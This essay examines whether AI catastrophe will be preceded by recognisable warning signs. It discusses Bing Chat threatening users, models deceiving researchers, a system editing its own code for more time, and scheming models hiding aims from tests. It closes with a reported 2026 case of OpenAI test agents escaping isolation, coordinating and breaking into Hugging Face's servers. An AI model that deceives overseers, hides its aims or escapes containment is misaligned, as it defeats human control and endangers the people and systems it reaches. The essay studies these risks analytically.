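But he also expects a catastrophe. Suppose he gives a 70 per cent chance that a decisive failure kills everyone before the deadline with no smaller disaster first, and a 20 per cent chance that no disaster happens by then and people survive. His expected gain then depends on when the money is paid.

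| Arrangement | Seller's expected gain |
|---|---|
| Both sides settle at the end | $0.50 |
| The buyer pays $35 at the start, and the seller pays $100 only after a disaster | $25 |
| The same, but the full $100 sits in a locked account until the end | −$45 |

When both sides settle at the end, the seller collects $35 in only a fifth of cases and loses $65 in a tenth. If he thought the catastrophe 75 per cent likely instead of 70, he would expect to lose money even though he was confident of winning the bet. Prepayment restores his expected profit of $25, but only if the buyer trusts that he will have $100 to pay out years later. A locked account protects the buyer, but the seller has to add $65 of his own, which he can't spend before the catastrophe and has only a one-in-five chance, by his own estimate, of getting back.

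The essay *Betting on AI risk* half-jokingly proposes a "Perennial AI Doom Swap", in which one side pays regular premiums and collects when a defined event occurs. Companies that insure against hurricanes could sell it, because they don't expect the world to end. The price would reflect how likely insurers think a disaster is, but it wouldn't show whether a period without disasters meant that AI was safe or that a dangerous system was waiting to act.

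Yudkowsky might not want to sell at these odds anyway, because his forecast of a final catastrophe allows for smaller disasters first.

The seller gains little credit either. Suppose an observer gives equal weight to three views: that disasters will come first, that catastrophe will come without them, and that AI is a normal technology. Under the first view, the chance of a quiet period that people survive is 40 per cent. Under the second it is 20 per cent, and under the third, say, 90. If that happens, the observer's probability for the normal-technology view rises from 33 to 60 per cent. The probability for the second view falls from 33 to 13 per cent, even though its supporters won the bet.

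## Bing Chat in 2023 and the claim that precursors go unrecognised

A bet on precursors would need judges who can tell a precursor from an ordinary malfunction. In February 2023, people disagreed about which of the two they were seeing in Bing Chat.

According to the programmer Simon Willison's *Notes from Bing Chat* (2024), Microsoft announced a chatbot for its Bing search engine on 7 February 2023. Users soon posted conversations in which the chatbot, code-named Sydney internally, insulted them, declared its love for them or begged them to free it. A user named Marvin von Hagen published its confidential instructions on Twitter. Five days later, he asked the chatbot for its opinion of him, and it searched the web, found his post and called him a potential threat. According to the encyclopaedia entry *Sydney (Microsoft)*, it added, "my rules are more important than not harming you".

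Evan Hubinger collected screenshots of such replies in *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned* (2023). In one, a user asked where the second *Avatar* film was showing. The chatbot insisted that the year was 2022, suggested that the user's phone had a virus and wrote, "You have not been a good user."

After a week, Microsoft published a review, which commenters quote in the thread under Hubinger's post. Microsoft said that chats of 15 or more questions could confuse the model, that the model sometimes copied the user's tone, and that most users would never see the problem. The company then limited the length of conversations. Mikhail Parakhin, an executive on the Bing team, said the problem was a surprise because the chatbot had run in several markets for a year without any such complaints.

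At least one user had complained about Bing Chat before Microsoft launched it. Willison's *This AI chatbot Sidney is misbehaving* quotes a report posted on a Microsoft forum on 23 November 2022, in which the user said the chatbot had told them, "I am beyond your feedback." The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI, which supplied the model, had also warned Microsoft before the launch that it needed more training, but Microsoft went ahead.

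### Was it a precursor?

Hubinger called the chatbot misaligned because it did not behave as Microsoft and OpenAI presumably wanted. One commenter objected that a language model can write "I'm thinking about ways to kill you" without having any plan to kill anyone. Others replied that nobody had a reliable way to tell invented text from real planning. They added that the difference might not matter much, because a model that has written a threat and can send requests over the internet might continue the story by carrying the threat out.

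The most detailed explanation in the thread is that Microsoft used an early version of GPT-4 without first training it on human ratings of its answers. Its writer later said this had been confirmed. If so, Bing Chat shows that a large company will skip a known safety step when in a hurry, but it shows much less about whether that step would work on a stronger model. Bing Chat could therefore be a precursor of a catastrophe caused by rushing and still be irrelevant to a treacherous turn.

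Nobody can yet settle whether Bing Chat was a precursor, because the answer depends on what would cause a later decisive failure. People who demand that everyone recognise precursors are therefore asking them to predict that cause.

### Gwern's argument

In *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* (2024), the pseudonymous essayist Gwern concludes from the reaction to Sydney that there will be no warning shots. He first posted the argument as a comment under Hubinger's collection, after the investor Marc Andreessen wrote "FREE SYDNEY" on social media.

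As Gwern uses the term, a warning shot does no harm. If soldiers at a checkpoint fire at a car and kill the people in it, nobody calls that a warning shot. Observers therefore have to infer a danger from a harmless event, and a sceptic can just as easily infer that there was no danger. Gwern says that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation", and that other people will see the same event as a minor bug that is easy to patch. Somebody who promises to worry about AI after a warning shot has therefore not said which events would convince them.

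He expects the first attempts at deception to look incompetent and even adorable, like a small child threatening to kill someone. Another comment in the thread quotes an example from the AI researcher Andrew Ng. His five-year-old daughter told her little brother to say she was hiding in the bathroom, but she whispered so loudly that Ng heard the whole plan. Ng concluded that if AI ever learns to deceive people, they will notice well in advance. Against this kind of reasoning, Gwern argues that children's threats are funny because almost all children grow up into ordinary moral adults, and that nobody has similar grounds for confidence about AI.

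Gwern compares Sydney to the near misses of the Cold War, which some people cite as proof that nuclear war was close and others as proof that it was never going to happen. He also mentions what accident investigators call the normalization of deviance. After a steel plant blows up, investigators usually find a series of earlier faults that the staff had got used to because none had caused an accident.

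His charge of circularity is fair against people who are waiting for a warning shot but won't say what would count as one, though not against anyone who names the event in advance. A commenter on another post, for example, suggested showing politicians and military officers the plan for a demonstration and getting them to agree beforehand to act if it succeeded.

Gwern also makes indifference sound more certain than it is. One commenter in the thread notes that nobody died at Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant that had a partial meltdown in 1979, yet the public reacted far more strongly than it did to several worse accidents. This supports Gwern's claim that public reaction depends on more than the facts, but it also shows that people sometimes treat a near miss as a catastrophe.

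### Absent or unrecognised

Hubinger and Gwern both expected no warning shots, but for incompatible reasons. In 2020, Hubinger forecast that deceptive systems would do no obvious harm after deployment until it was too late. Gwern expects plenty of incidents but thinks people will explain them away. The table compares these forecasts with the more hopeful forecast that people will recognise precursors when they happen.

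| | Precursors are absent | Precursors happen and people explain them away | Precursors happen and people recognise them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident records | Accidents and misuse, but no system that does harm while pursuing an aim of its own | Many small cases of deception or resistance, which return in newer models | Similar cases at first, but particular faults stop returning |
| Developers' explanations | Ordinary errors, and the explanations hold up | A different excuse each time, such as a long chat or an odd prompt, and a quick patch | A common cause, published with the evidence |
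| Expert opinion | Little change, because there is nothing new to argue about | Lasting disagreement about what each incident means | Many former sceptics become worried |

Yudkowsky described to Shah a scenario in which developers recognise the warning but cannot repair the fault. In that scenario, the records would look like those in the middle column and the opinions like those in the right column.

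Microsoft's explanation of Bing Chat fits the middle column well, and so does the split in opinion. Within weeks, posts appeared with titles such as *Bing chat is the AI fire alarm* and *Bing's threats are a warning shot*, while a commenter under Hubinger's post thought the chatbot was as ready for release as most software.

It is less clear whether the fault returned. Gwern reports Sydney-like behaviour in Microsoft's Copilot, in Claude 3 Opus and especially in the raw version of Meta's Llama 3.1, which had not been trained to act as an assistant. He takes this as evidence that the patches fixed nothing fundamental. But he also explains that later models learned about Sydney from the many web pages that quote it. A model that imitates a famous character doesn't necessarily have the fault that produced the character. A better test would be to see whether a stronger model, trained without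 any text about Sydney, shows the same hostility.

### The Lemoine effect

In *The Lemoine Effect*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares give a theory of why precursors might get harder to recognise over time. The effect is named after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was ridiculed for claiming that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. According to the theory, the most easily alarmed person always raises an alarm first, when AI is still too weak to justify it, and other people correctly dismiss it. By the time AI is strong enough to justify the alarm, everybody has learned that only foolish people raise it.

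Yudkowsky and Soares list several warning signs that they say the world has ignored. Bing Chat wrote about engineering deadly viruses and stealing nuclear codes, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude deceived researchers, and a system from Sakana AI tried to edit its own code to give itself more time for a task. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that none of these systems was dangerous and that some may only have been playing the role of a rogue AI. They argue that films and novels taught people to expect a bright red line, but that real systems first cross "a dull reddish-brown line", which companies and governments get used to ignoring.

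Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose each incident has a 5 per cent chance of convincing the people who could act on it. After 20 incidents, the chance that at least one has convinced them is 64 per cent, and after 100 it is over 99 per cent. Now suppose that each dismissal makes people a fifth less receptive, so that the chance at incident *k* is

0.05 × 0.8^(k − 1).

The total chance of ever convincing them is then only about 22 per cent, however many incidents there are.

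But if each incident is also a quarter more alarming than the one before, the two effects cancel out (0.8 × 1.25 = 1) and the chance stays at 5 per cent. So the Lemoine effect prevents recognition only if people's tolerance grows faster than the incidents do. Somebody who expects rapidly growing disasters can accept that the effect exists and still expect people to notice.

There is little direct evidence for the effect. Lemoine's claim was about consciousness, so the response to it may be a poor guide to future responses to theft or sabotage. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that developers reacted by changing what their models say about consciousness. Anthropic's instructions for Claude Opus 4, for example, had it treat the subject as an open question. Anthropic shaped what the model said without being able to check whether it was conscious, but treating the question as open may also have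 been the honest answer.

### How people could misread a disaster

Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, argues in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* that people might not recognise even mass deaths as an AI disaster. She imagines an AI that controls machines in intensive care units and kills thousands of patients to minimise costs and suffering. The news comes out one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power cut and another a bad software update, while lawyers look for explanations that protect their clients. A victim's family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the true cause, most people have settled on another explanation or moved on, and some start debating whether such patients should have been kept alive at all.

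Elmore concludes that an event becomes a warning shot only for people who already understand what it would mean. She says her own came when she first saw ChatGPT hold a conversation, an event that harmed nobody. She therefore thinks a disaster would help the campaigners who hope for one only if they had already persuaded people. She also finds it callous to hope for a disaster.

Her hospital story is plausible for the first few weeks, but less so after that, because investigators trying to explain thousands of deaths on machines run by the same software would look for what the hospitals had in common. One commenter replied that accidents are useful mainly to engineers, who can study a real failure in detail, as investigators do after an air crash. On that view, a precursor could do a lot of good even if the public misunderstood it completely, provided the engineers had the logs and the authority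 to act.

People can also identify the cause and draw the wrong lesson. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a terrorist who tricks an AI into helping with a biological weapon. They suggest that AI companies might respond that the model was too stupid to notice the trick and that a smarter one is needed. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* makes a similar forecast about cyberattacks. When Anthropic disclosed in 2025 that attackers had used Claude to run most of a hacking operation, it argued that the same abilities made Claude crucial for defence. That may well be true, and even if it is only partly true, it is harder to rebut than an excuse.

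The same post describes how gradual change can prevent an event from standing out. Police drones that drop tear gas caused outrage in the regions where they appeared and no lasting response elsewhere. Armed robots were once a standard example of something that would shock everybody, but when Ukrainian forces captured a position using only unmanned machines in April 2026, most coverage treated it as defence industry news.

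### Damage on a national scale

Some people accept that small incidents go unrecognised as precursors but deny that large ones would. In a LessWrong discussion, one commenter expected that AI would cause problems for a whole country before any final catastrophe, such as a bank run followed by an economic collapse, and that people would then pay attention. The other participant thought that even a financial disaster might not be enough, and that AI would probably have to kill several people in some way other than a car crash. The first commenter answered that different people need different warnings, and that Google's chief executive might need only to see Microsoft lose a half-trillion-dollar lawsuit over its AI.

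Past attacks give this view some support. In 2021, criminals locked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the south-eastern United States. The company shut the pipeline down, drivers queued for petrol and the White House got involved, although the attackers never touched the pipeline's controls. A technically more impressive attack cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians in 2015, but few people outside the security profession remember it. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* concludes that disruption to daily life gets far more attention than technical sophistication. It is pessimistic about AI, but allows that the public might eventually lose patience with repeated attacks and stop believing that more AI is the remedy.

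People can pay attention to the damage without worrying about decisive failure, though. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie of CeSIA counts a warning shot as convincing only if it wins over most policy-makers. He cites a study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues that asked sceptics what would change their minds. The sceptics put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.1 per cent. They said they would raise this to 1 per cent if evaluators found an AI that could copy itself and avoid being shut down, but only to 0.25 per cent if a series of AI incidents killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage.

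The sceptics say that a laboratory finding would multiply their odds of catastrophe by about ten, and that 100,000 deaths would multiply them by two and a half. This makes sense if they see the deaths as accidents and the laboratory finding as a precursor. Segerie considers and rejects a more hopeful explanation, that the sceptics expect the public to react so strongly to 100,000 deaths that a later catastrophe becomes less likely. The sceptics are also predicting their own reactions, which might be different if they had just lived through such a disaster. People would find it very hard to deny the harm of a national-scale disaster, but they could fairly easily decide that it had no bearing on extinction.

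### Whether the no-warning forecast can be refuted

It is reasonable to ask whether anything could prove pessimists such as Yudkowsky and Soares wrong. A pessimist can say that precursors are absent if there are no incidents, or that they go unrecognised if incidents occur and people dismiss them. Yudkowsky and Soares also allow for a warning that comes too late or leads to a confused response.

Each forecast rules things out on its own, and so does a mixture of the two. The percentages below are invented, and the "mixed" column gives the first two forecasts equal weight.

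| What happens | Absent | Explained away | Mixed | Recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No precursors | 80 | 15 | 47.5 | 5 |
| Precursors that people dismiss | 15 | 75 | 45 | 35 |
| Precursors that people recognise | 5 | 10 | 7.5 | 60 |

An observer who starts undecided between the mixed view and the hopeful one should lower the probability of the mixed view from 50 to 11 per cent if people recognise the precursors, but raise it only to 56 per cent if people dismiss them. The pessimist gets little credit for predicting the dismissal because the mixed view hedges between two forecasts. Gwern's bolder forecast would rise to 68 per cent in the same circumstances.

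A more serious difficulty is that people may be right to dismiss an incident, as they usually would be if AI is a normal technology. Counting dismissed incidents therefore can't show whether they were precursors. It helps more to see what happens to the fault in stronger systems, and to write down beforehand what would count as recognition. The following observations would then count against the pessimists:

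- **A deployed system does serious damage while hiding an aim that nobody gave it, and people stop it.** This would refute the strict forecast that precursors are absent. The deceptions by o1 and Claude already weaken that forecast if they were more than role-play, but they did no public damage, so Hubinger's version survives them.
- **Developers trace an incident to its cause and repair it, and outside testers cannot find the fault in several stronger models.** This would count against Gwern's claim that patches leave the fundamental problem in place. Testers would have to rule out that the models had merely learned to hide it.
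- **Sceptics say in advance what would convince them, it happens, and most of them change their minds.** Gwern's argument implies that they would find a reason not to.
- **Experts inside and outside the AI companies agree on what an incident meant.** Yudkowsky and Soares say there will never be such a consensus about any single observation, because developers have an incentive to play down bad news even to themselves.
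- **A company or government gives up something valuable for a long time because of an incident that killed nobody.** A pause of a few weeks would be weak evidence, since a firm might need that long to write a patch, and people disagree about how to read the reactions to the Hugging Face breach of 2026 for much the same reason.
- **People laugh at an alarm and later take the same alarm seriously when a stronger system justifies it.** One clear case would show that the Lemoine effect is not a general rule, and several would make it a poor guide to what happens next.

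## The restatements of 2025

The failures of weak AI systems support or undermine a forecast only if they are evidence about strong ones. Two works published in 2025 gave nearly opposite answers about how much evidence they provide. In April, Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that people will learn to handle AI by using it, as they did with electricity. In September, Yudkowsky and Soares argued in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that nobody can test those lessons in the one situation where they matter, and that governments should halt the race to superintelligence.

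### The first critical try

The book's central argument goes back to *AGI Ruin*, the list of reasons for pessimism that Yudkowsky published in June 2022 and MIRI keeps on its website. Its third item is that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time anybody runs a system that would kill everyone if it had the wrong aims.

A system is dangerous in this sense because of what it can do, regardless of its test scores. Yudkowsky's examples include an AI that could design self-copying molecular machines and pay a stranger over the internet to mix the ingredients, and one that could break into enough computers to build something smarter than itself. He thinks alignment is possible, and writes that with unlimited retries people would find out within a hundred years which ideas work. He would also accept an imperfect result, a powerful AI with a less than even chance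 of killing more than a billion people.

The argument runs as follows:

1. Developers can safely train and test their methods only on systems too weak to win, because a failed test on a stronger one would be fatal.
2. A system that could win is in a new situation, since it has an option that weaker systems lack.
3. The methods therefore have to work the first time in a situation where nobody has tried them.
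4. Developers can't avoid this by building only weak systems, because somebody else will build a strong one. Yudkowsky guesses that five others could destroy the world within two years of the first developer who could.

Yudkowsky also argues that many problems will appear late. One is an AI that changes its outward behaviour to fool its programmers, which takes a fairly capable system. If this problem appears at a typical point, about half of the problems of superintelligence will show up only after AI systems have started to fool people. He offers this only as the guess someone would make knowing nothing else. It would be too high if deception were the ninth of ten problems to appear, because researchers would have seen nearly all of them by then. He accepts that researchers could try to produce the late problems early, in a laboratory. But they would have to predict all of them, create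 them in the right form and find solutions that still work in a stronger system.

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the problem in their supplement with a co-worker called Bob. You are thinking of making Bob the dictator of your country, so you first make him mock dictator of your town. If he abuses his power there, the townspeople can beat him up and deny him the real job, so you learn little from his good behaviour in the town about what he will do with an army. A commenter quotes the passage under Barak's *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025).

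Researchers might get around this by reading an AI's mind, or by making it believe it could take over. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that both methods rely on an untested theory of how the AI thinks and how its thinking will change as it becomes smarter.

Another commenter tried to quantify such a trick with a hypothetical AI whose chance of taking over rises by one percentage point a day, and which will act once it believes the chance is 23 per cent. The developer persuades one copy that its chance is five points higher than it is. The copy tries on day 18 and probably fails, which gives the developer a failed takeover to study. But an AI that acts at 23 per cent would usually fail even without the trick. If the AI instead waits for 95 per cent, the same trick provokes an attempt with a 90 per cent chance of success, and no sensible company would run that experiment.

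The first-critical-try argument does not predict how much damage AI will do before that try. Bob's term as mock dictator could be quiet or disastrous for the town, and in either case nobody would have seen how he acts with an army. Yudkowsky and Soares could therefore keep the argument even if AI failures grew for years. They would have to give it up if the methods people developed in response to those failures kept working as AI systems gained real opportunities to seize power.

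### What Yudkowsky and Soares forecast

In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares begin the page titled *Will there be warning shots?* with the word "Maybe", and their answer depends on the kind of event. People often credit them with forecasting that there will be no warning. The page does contain the sentence "Superintelligences don't give warning shots", which sounds like that forecast when quoted alone.

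| Event | What Yudkowsky and Soares expect |
|---|---|
| AI systems lie, cheat or try to escape in laboratory tests | It already happens, and the world has mostly shrugged |
| A major event makes people much more alarmed about AI | Maybe. It "doesn't seem like an easy call" |
| Harm grows in proportion to ability | No. An AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence doesn't destroy a tenth of the planet |
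| A superintelligence causes a disaster that people survive | No, because it would not make such a clumsy mistake |
| A much weaker AI causes a disaster clear enough to alarm people | Possible, but there is a good chance that people would not respond by restricting superintelligence |

They add that AI systems might do nothing unmistakably alarming while still too weak to be dangerous. This is the closest they come to the unqualified forecast.

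Someone who expects disasters to grow as AI becomes more capable can still accept the remark about a tenth of the planet, which only rules out growth in proportion to ability. If an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence killed one person in ten thousand, about 800,000 people would die. That is a thousandth of the toll that proportional growth would imply, but still thousands of times Bensinger's threshold for a sudden disaster.

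Yudkowsky and Soares fear that people will draw wrong lessons, such as that companies should hurry to build a better AI, as in their story of the terrorist. They use the COVID-19 pandemic to show how a society can miss even an obvious lesson. They argue that even a small chance that the virus came from a laboratory should have been enough to end experiments that make viruses deadlier. Few scientists do such experiments, and Yudkowsky and Soares think the work has brought little benefit. It was still continuing in August 2025 with few restrictions, and they suspect that the political quarrel over the virus has made it harder to stop.

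But they also describe how the wrong lesson could lead to the policy they want. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, by terrorists based mainly in Afghanistan, the United States overthrew the largely unrelated government of Iraq, because some officials already wanted to and now had an excuse. Similarly, politicians who were prepared might use a small disaster caused by a stupid AI to ban superintelligence. This is a reason to prepare for a warning shot, and they would have little cause to give it if they were sure none would come.

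Max Harms, who works at MIRI, goes further in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025). He doubts that anyone believes people will have no chance to notice warning signs, and says developers already see a steady trickle of them. Even the book's takeover story allows for warnings. Harms quotes a passage in which the company might have alerted the government, officials might have argued in a president's office about whether to continue, and caution might have won, until foreign spies stole a copy of the AI and more reckless people ran it.

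Gwern and Hubinger came closer to the flat forecast. Yudkowsky and Soares have a safer position that is harder to test, because it is consistent with both a quiet few years and a stupid AI killing thousands of people. The one outcome it clearly rules out is people catching a hostile superintelligence in the act and stopping it.

### Harm at the pace of deployment

Narayanan and Kapoor begin with how technologies spread. In his slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan follows one example through four stages. Researchers invented language models, companies built them into code editors, and individuals began using those editors to write simple apps. Eventually people may adapt and have software made for them personally. A method can hurt people outside the laboratory only once somebody puts it into a product that other people rely on.

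Adoption is slowest where mistakes are most dangerous. According to one summary of *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor think that the use of AI in such fields lags decades behind what the technology can do, because organisations change slowly and regulators set limits. They also think that a model's exam results are a poor guide to its effect on the economy. According to Aalborg University, which assigns the essay in a course on AI policy, it concludes that existing institutions are enough to keep AI under human control.

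On this view, AI causes harm in one use at a time, roughly in the order in which people come to trust it with things. Each harm gives engineers, insurers and courts a limited problem to solve before the next use spreads. In October 2023, for example, a driverless car belonging to Cruise dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street after another car had knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors, its main owner, stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024. That single injury helped end the service, while Cruise's rival Waymo kept expanding.

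Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to misalignment. They argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that a system would have to do unimportant jobs reliably before anyone gave it consequential ones, so a system that took its orders absurdly literally would fail early. They regard deception as an engineering problem that developers can handle during testing and use.

Bob passes almost exactly this test. Promotion on a good record removes systems that are incompetent or impulsive, but a patient hostile system would be promoted along with the honest ones. Narayanan and Kapoor have a better answer, which is to make nobody dictator. If each system has only the access it needs for its job, and banks and laboratories are hard for anyone to attack, a hostile system gains much less from a good record.

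Their argument depends on slow adoption, so it is weakest where adoption is fast. Hundreds of millions of people began using chatbots within a few years without any regulator's approval. A laboratory can also use its most capable model internally, to write code and run experiments, before any customer has access to it, and slow adoption by hospitals and courts offers no protection there.

The economist Robin Hanson, who has argued with Yudkowsky about takeoff since 2008, gave another reason in 2023 to expect useful failures first. He said that the companies that make AI systems and the customers who use them bear most of the financial losses from the systems' mistakes. They also see how the systems behave every day, so they have good reason to test them and correct small faults early. Hanson expected even the worst failures to look like managers stealing from a firm's owners, or like a military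 coup, which are bad for the organisation concerned but seldom threaten the rest of the world.

Hanson also suggested a way to make companies pay attention to precursors. Courts would multiply the damages for an accident according to how closely it resembled the start of a runaway AI takeover:

damages = harm × F^N,

where *F* is a number greater than 1 and *N* counts the warning signs that contributed to the harm, from a list of eight. The list includes deliberate deception, stealing from outsiders and fighting the owners for control. If *F* were 2, a company whose AI did $10 million of harm and showed those three signs would pay $80 million. An ordinary error that did the same harm would cost it $10 million.

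Hanson's argument works for faults that owners notice. If an AI hides its thefts, its owner bears the losses without learning from them, and if it is still waiting for a better opportunity, there are no losses yet to learn from. The liability rule has the same limit, since it can punish precursors only if they occur.

### Reviewers who accept the risk but not the break

Several reviewers of the book take the danger of an AI takeover seriously but reject the sharp division between the time before AI can win and the time after. They don't all reject the same premise.

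The computer scientist Boaz Barak, who works on safety at OpenAI, rejects the idea that wrong aims could stay hidden as AI gets stronger. In his *non-review*, he calls the book's outlook "binary". He expects AI to surpass humans in different skills at different times, with no single moment of transition, while people use the same AI to improve their defences. He also expects more accidents and harmful outcomes long before any AI could kill everyone. In the comments, he adds that if humanity is heading for extinction, the harm will grow exponentially before then.

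He supports this by imagining a long series of models, each slightly more capable than the last and trusted with slightly more work. Bob becomes an intern, then a manager, then the real mayor of a town. For the disaster to come without warning, some model would have to secretly develop takeover as its only aim and leave the takeover to a later model. It would also have to hide this perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. Barak thinks some would be caught, because many copies would be running at several companies. He does not claim that people would then fix the problem, but writes that if they fail, they will have "had many shots and missed them all".

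In a long discussion of Barak's post, other safety researchers gave him several reasons to doubt this. One, who had co-written a paper with him on scheming, in which AI systems covertly pursue their own aims, expected the observed rate of misbehaviour to fall to zero by default, which would look like progress. The co-author expected this because models are getting better at recognising tests and companies have commercial reasons to train against whatever misbehaviour they see.

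Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research described the difficulty using two levels of ability. Hostile systems can reliably hide above level X, and can take over above a much higher level, Y. Researchers can study only systems below X, but their methods have to work up to Y. Near X, a treatment that seems to cure a system may only have made it slightly better at hiding. Greenblatt called this example fairly pessimistic and agreed with Barak that researchers will probably be able to study scheming beforehand, but he thought they could easily do it badly, especially in a hurry.

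Kokotajlo accepted that progress would be continuous but expected it to be fast. He did not expect people to catch an AI after it had schemed against its developer, taken over the data centre and caused further trouble. He said that if he expected this to happen repeatedly, he would think people had several chances to learn how to control AI that powerful. He therefore agrees with Barak about the value of such failures but disagrees about whether they will happen.

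In the most useful reply, a commenter suggested that failures may gradually become more likely without gradually becoming larger. If one model has a one in a million chance of causing a total catastrophe each year, and later models have chances of one in 100,000, one in 10,000 and so on, the danger grows smoothly, but there is no visible damage until the catastrophe. Barak's forecast depends on the size of failures growing gradually too. That is reasonable to expect of theft and sabotage, which can be small or large, but less so of an AI that would only ever act to take over.

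Another commenter described the problem as a game that people can lose only once. They may align one superintelligence and face a smarter one the following year. If each of 20 generations independently had a 98 per cent chance of going well, the chance of all 20 going well would be about 67 per cent. People would learn from each success, so the odds might improve, but a good record would not make up for one failure.

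In *More Was Possible*, a review in the magazine *Asterisk*, Collier objected that the book's claim about having only one shot requires a sudden jump in ability. She thinks people will have more than one shot if progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast. She wrote that Yudkowsky had told her his arguments don't depend on a fast takeoff, and that she disagreed.

In reply, Harms compared a superintelligence to an asteroid heading for Earth. People already have spacecraft and a lot of relevant knowledge, but they would get only one attempt to deflect it, because a miss would be fatal. He accepted that a weaker AI that tried to take over and failed might teach people something useful, but said they would still have no experience with an AI that could succeed.

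Replying in the comments, Collier withdrew her claim that the book relies on an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster, and called her wording inaccurate. But she still thought the book's argument needed a radical break between the dangerous AI and earlier ones. In the book's story, a model called Sable thinks for sixteen hours and works out that it can escape. Collier asked why the lessons from cheating in current models would be useless if Sable's behaviour is only a stronger form of it. Another commenter replied that earlier versions of Sable had probably had the same idea but lacked the ability to carry it out. This makes the story more continuous, but it also means the developers could have found the idea in those earlier versions.

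Collier also rejects the premise that any misaligned superintelligence could take over the world. She expects a huge range of ability in which AI systems outperform human experts but still can't defeat humanity on their own. The biologists she consulted doubted that an AI could design the necessary weapons without many slow experiments. Kokotajlo argued in 2020, and Soares in 2021, that this range is narrow. If Collier is right, an AI that misjudged its chances could do enormous damage and still lose.

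Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, agrees with something like the book's claim about what would happen if somebody built superintelligence with today's methods in a world like today's. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (2025), he rejects the further premise that changes in the world before superintelligence is built won't matter. He expects that by then researchers will have worked with much more powerful AI than today's and will be used to seeing it do unintended things with noticeably bad results. He thinks this period offers many chances to reduce the risk, including by using AI for safety research. A commenter compared his hopes to getting from alchemy to a successful first Moon landing in about three years. Shlegeris also sees a substantial risk from AI that is far from superintelligent. Such a system could more easily fail if it tried to cause a catastrophe, so visible failed attempts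 are more plausible on his view.

The philosopher William MacAskill rejects the inference from "safety work is not enough" to "safety work is hopeless". He answered Rob Bensinger's *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) at length, and put the risk of an AI takeover between 1 and 40 per cent. Defenders of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* had said that the book calls present safety work insufficient, and that critics misread this as "irrelevant". MacAskill asked how anyone could be so confident that all such work will be insufficient, even with help from AI about as capable as people. His best guess is that once AI automates AI research, the field will make three to five years' progress in one year, and he gives much larger jumps a 10 to 20 per cent chance. Bensinger later acknowledged to Shlegeris that he had been too confident in his reading of MacAskill's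 views.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, recommended the book, though Collier notes that he is much less certain than its authors. In his *Book Review*, he describes a split between incrementalists, who favour a moderate message, and MIRI, which hopes that a blunt one will rouse the public. According to Shlegeris, Alexander also complained about the sudden leap in ability that starts the book's fictional takeover, and Yudkowsky responded. Shlegeris finds the leap less implausible than Alexander does, but thinks that engineers would increase the computing power in steps, if only for practical reasons, and so have more chances to notice something wrong.

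Harms also replied to the blogger Bentham's Bulldog in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*. According to a summary, Harms thinks the blogger is overconfident about warning shots and is wrong to multiply the probabilities of separate steps. Soares had made much the same objection to Carlsmith's method. The objection matters for warning shots because a system that has kept its wrong aims through training and testing is probably good at hiding them.

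### Whether anyone has moved

None of these writers seems to have publicly given up their central premise in 2026. The clearest changes of mind are earlier or smaller. Shlegeris argued for a sudden arrival until about 2020, when he began to change his views on takeoff speeds, and Collier corrected her wording in her exchange with Harms. Narayanan and Kapoor published a companion guide to their essay in September 2025 and announced that they would expand it into a book.

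*Warning shots for AI existential risk*, from the summer of 2026, starts from the book's thesis and still calls for a halt. It grants that many people are waiting for more evidence, and attributes this partly to the large gap between the harm AI does now and the harm it might do later. That concession is more consistent with the supplement's "maybe" than with a confident forecast of growing disasters.

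Barak had asked what evidence from current AI would change Yudkowsky's expectations. Under his post, a commenter who shares many of Yudkowsky's doubts proposed that models should fail almost no safety tests within their abilities, and should practically never lie in their reasoning, delete a company's code or feed a user's delusions. Another commenter warned that any fall in the failure rate would then look like progress. The first commenter offered an alternative that would be much harder to fake, which was for humans to fully understand how GPT-2 Small works, a 2019 OpenAI model that is tiny by current standards.

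## The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 as a disputed test

The commenter under Barak's post wanted models that almost never fail a safety test within their abilities. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped their closed environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible.

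Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. One was a technical report by OpenAI. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), described what the three researchers found when OpenAI let them examine its records. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research.

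### What the agents did

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and it had switched off some safeguards to see their full ability. Each agent had to exploit a particular software flaw and retrieve a string of data, called a flag, as proof. From 7 July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of these agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. About 95 per cent of those involved in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available.

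The test's designers estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of its tasks were unintentionally impossible, because the flaw couldn't be used in the intended way. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and on 8 July one of them left a request for help where other agents could read it.

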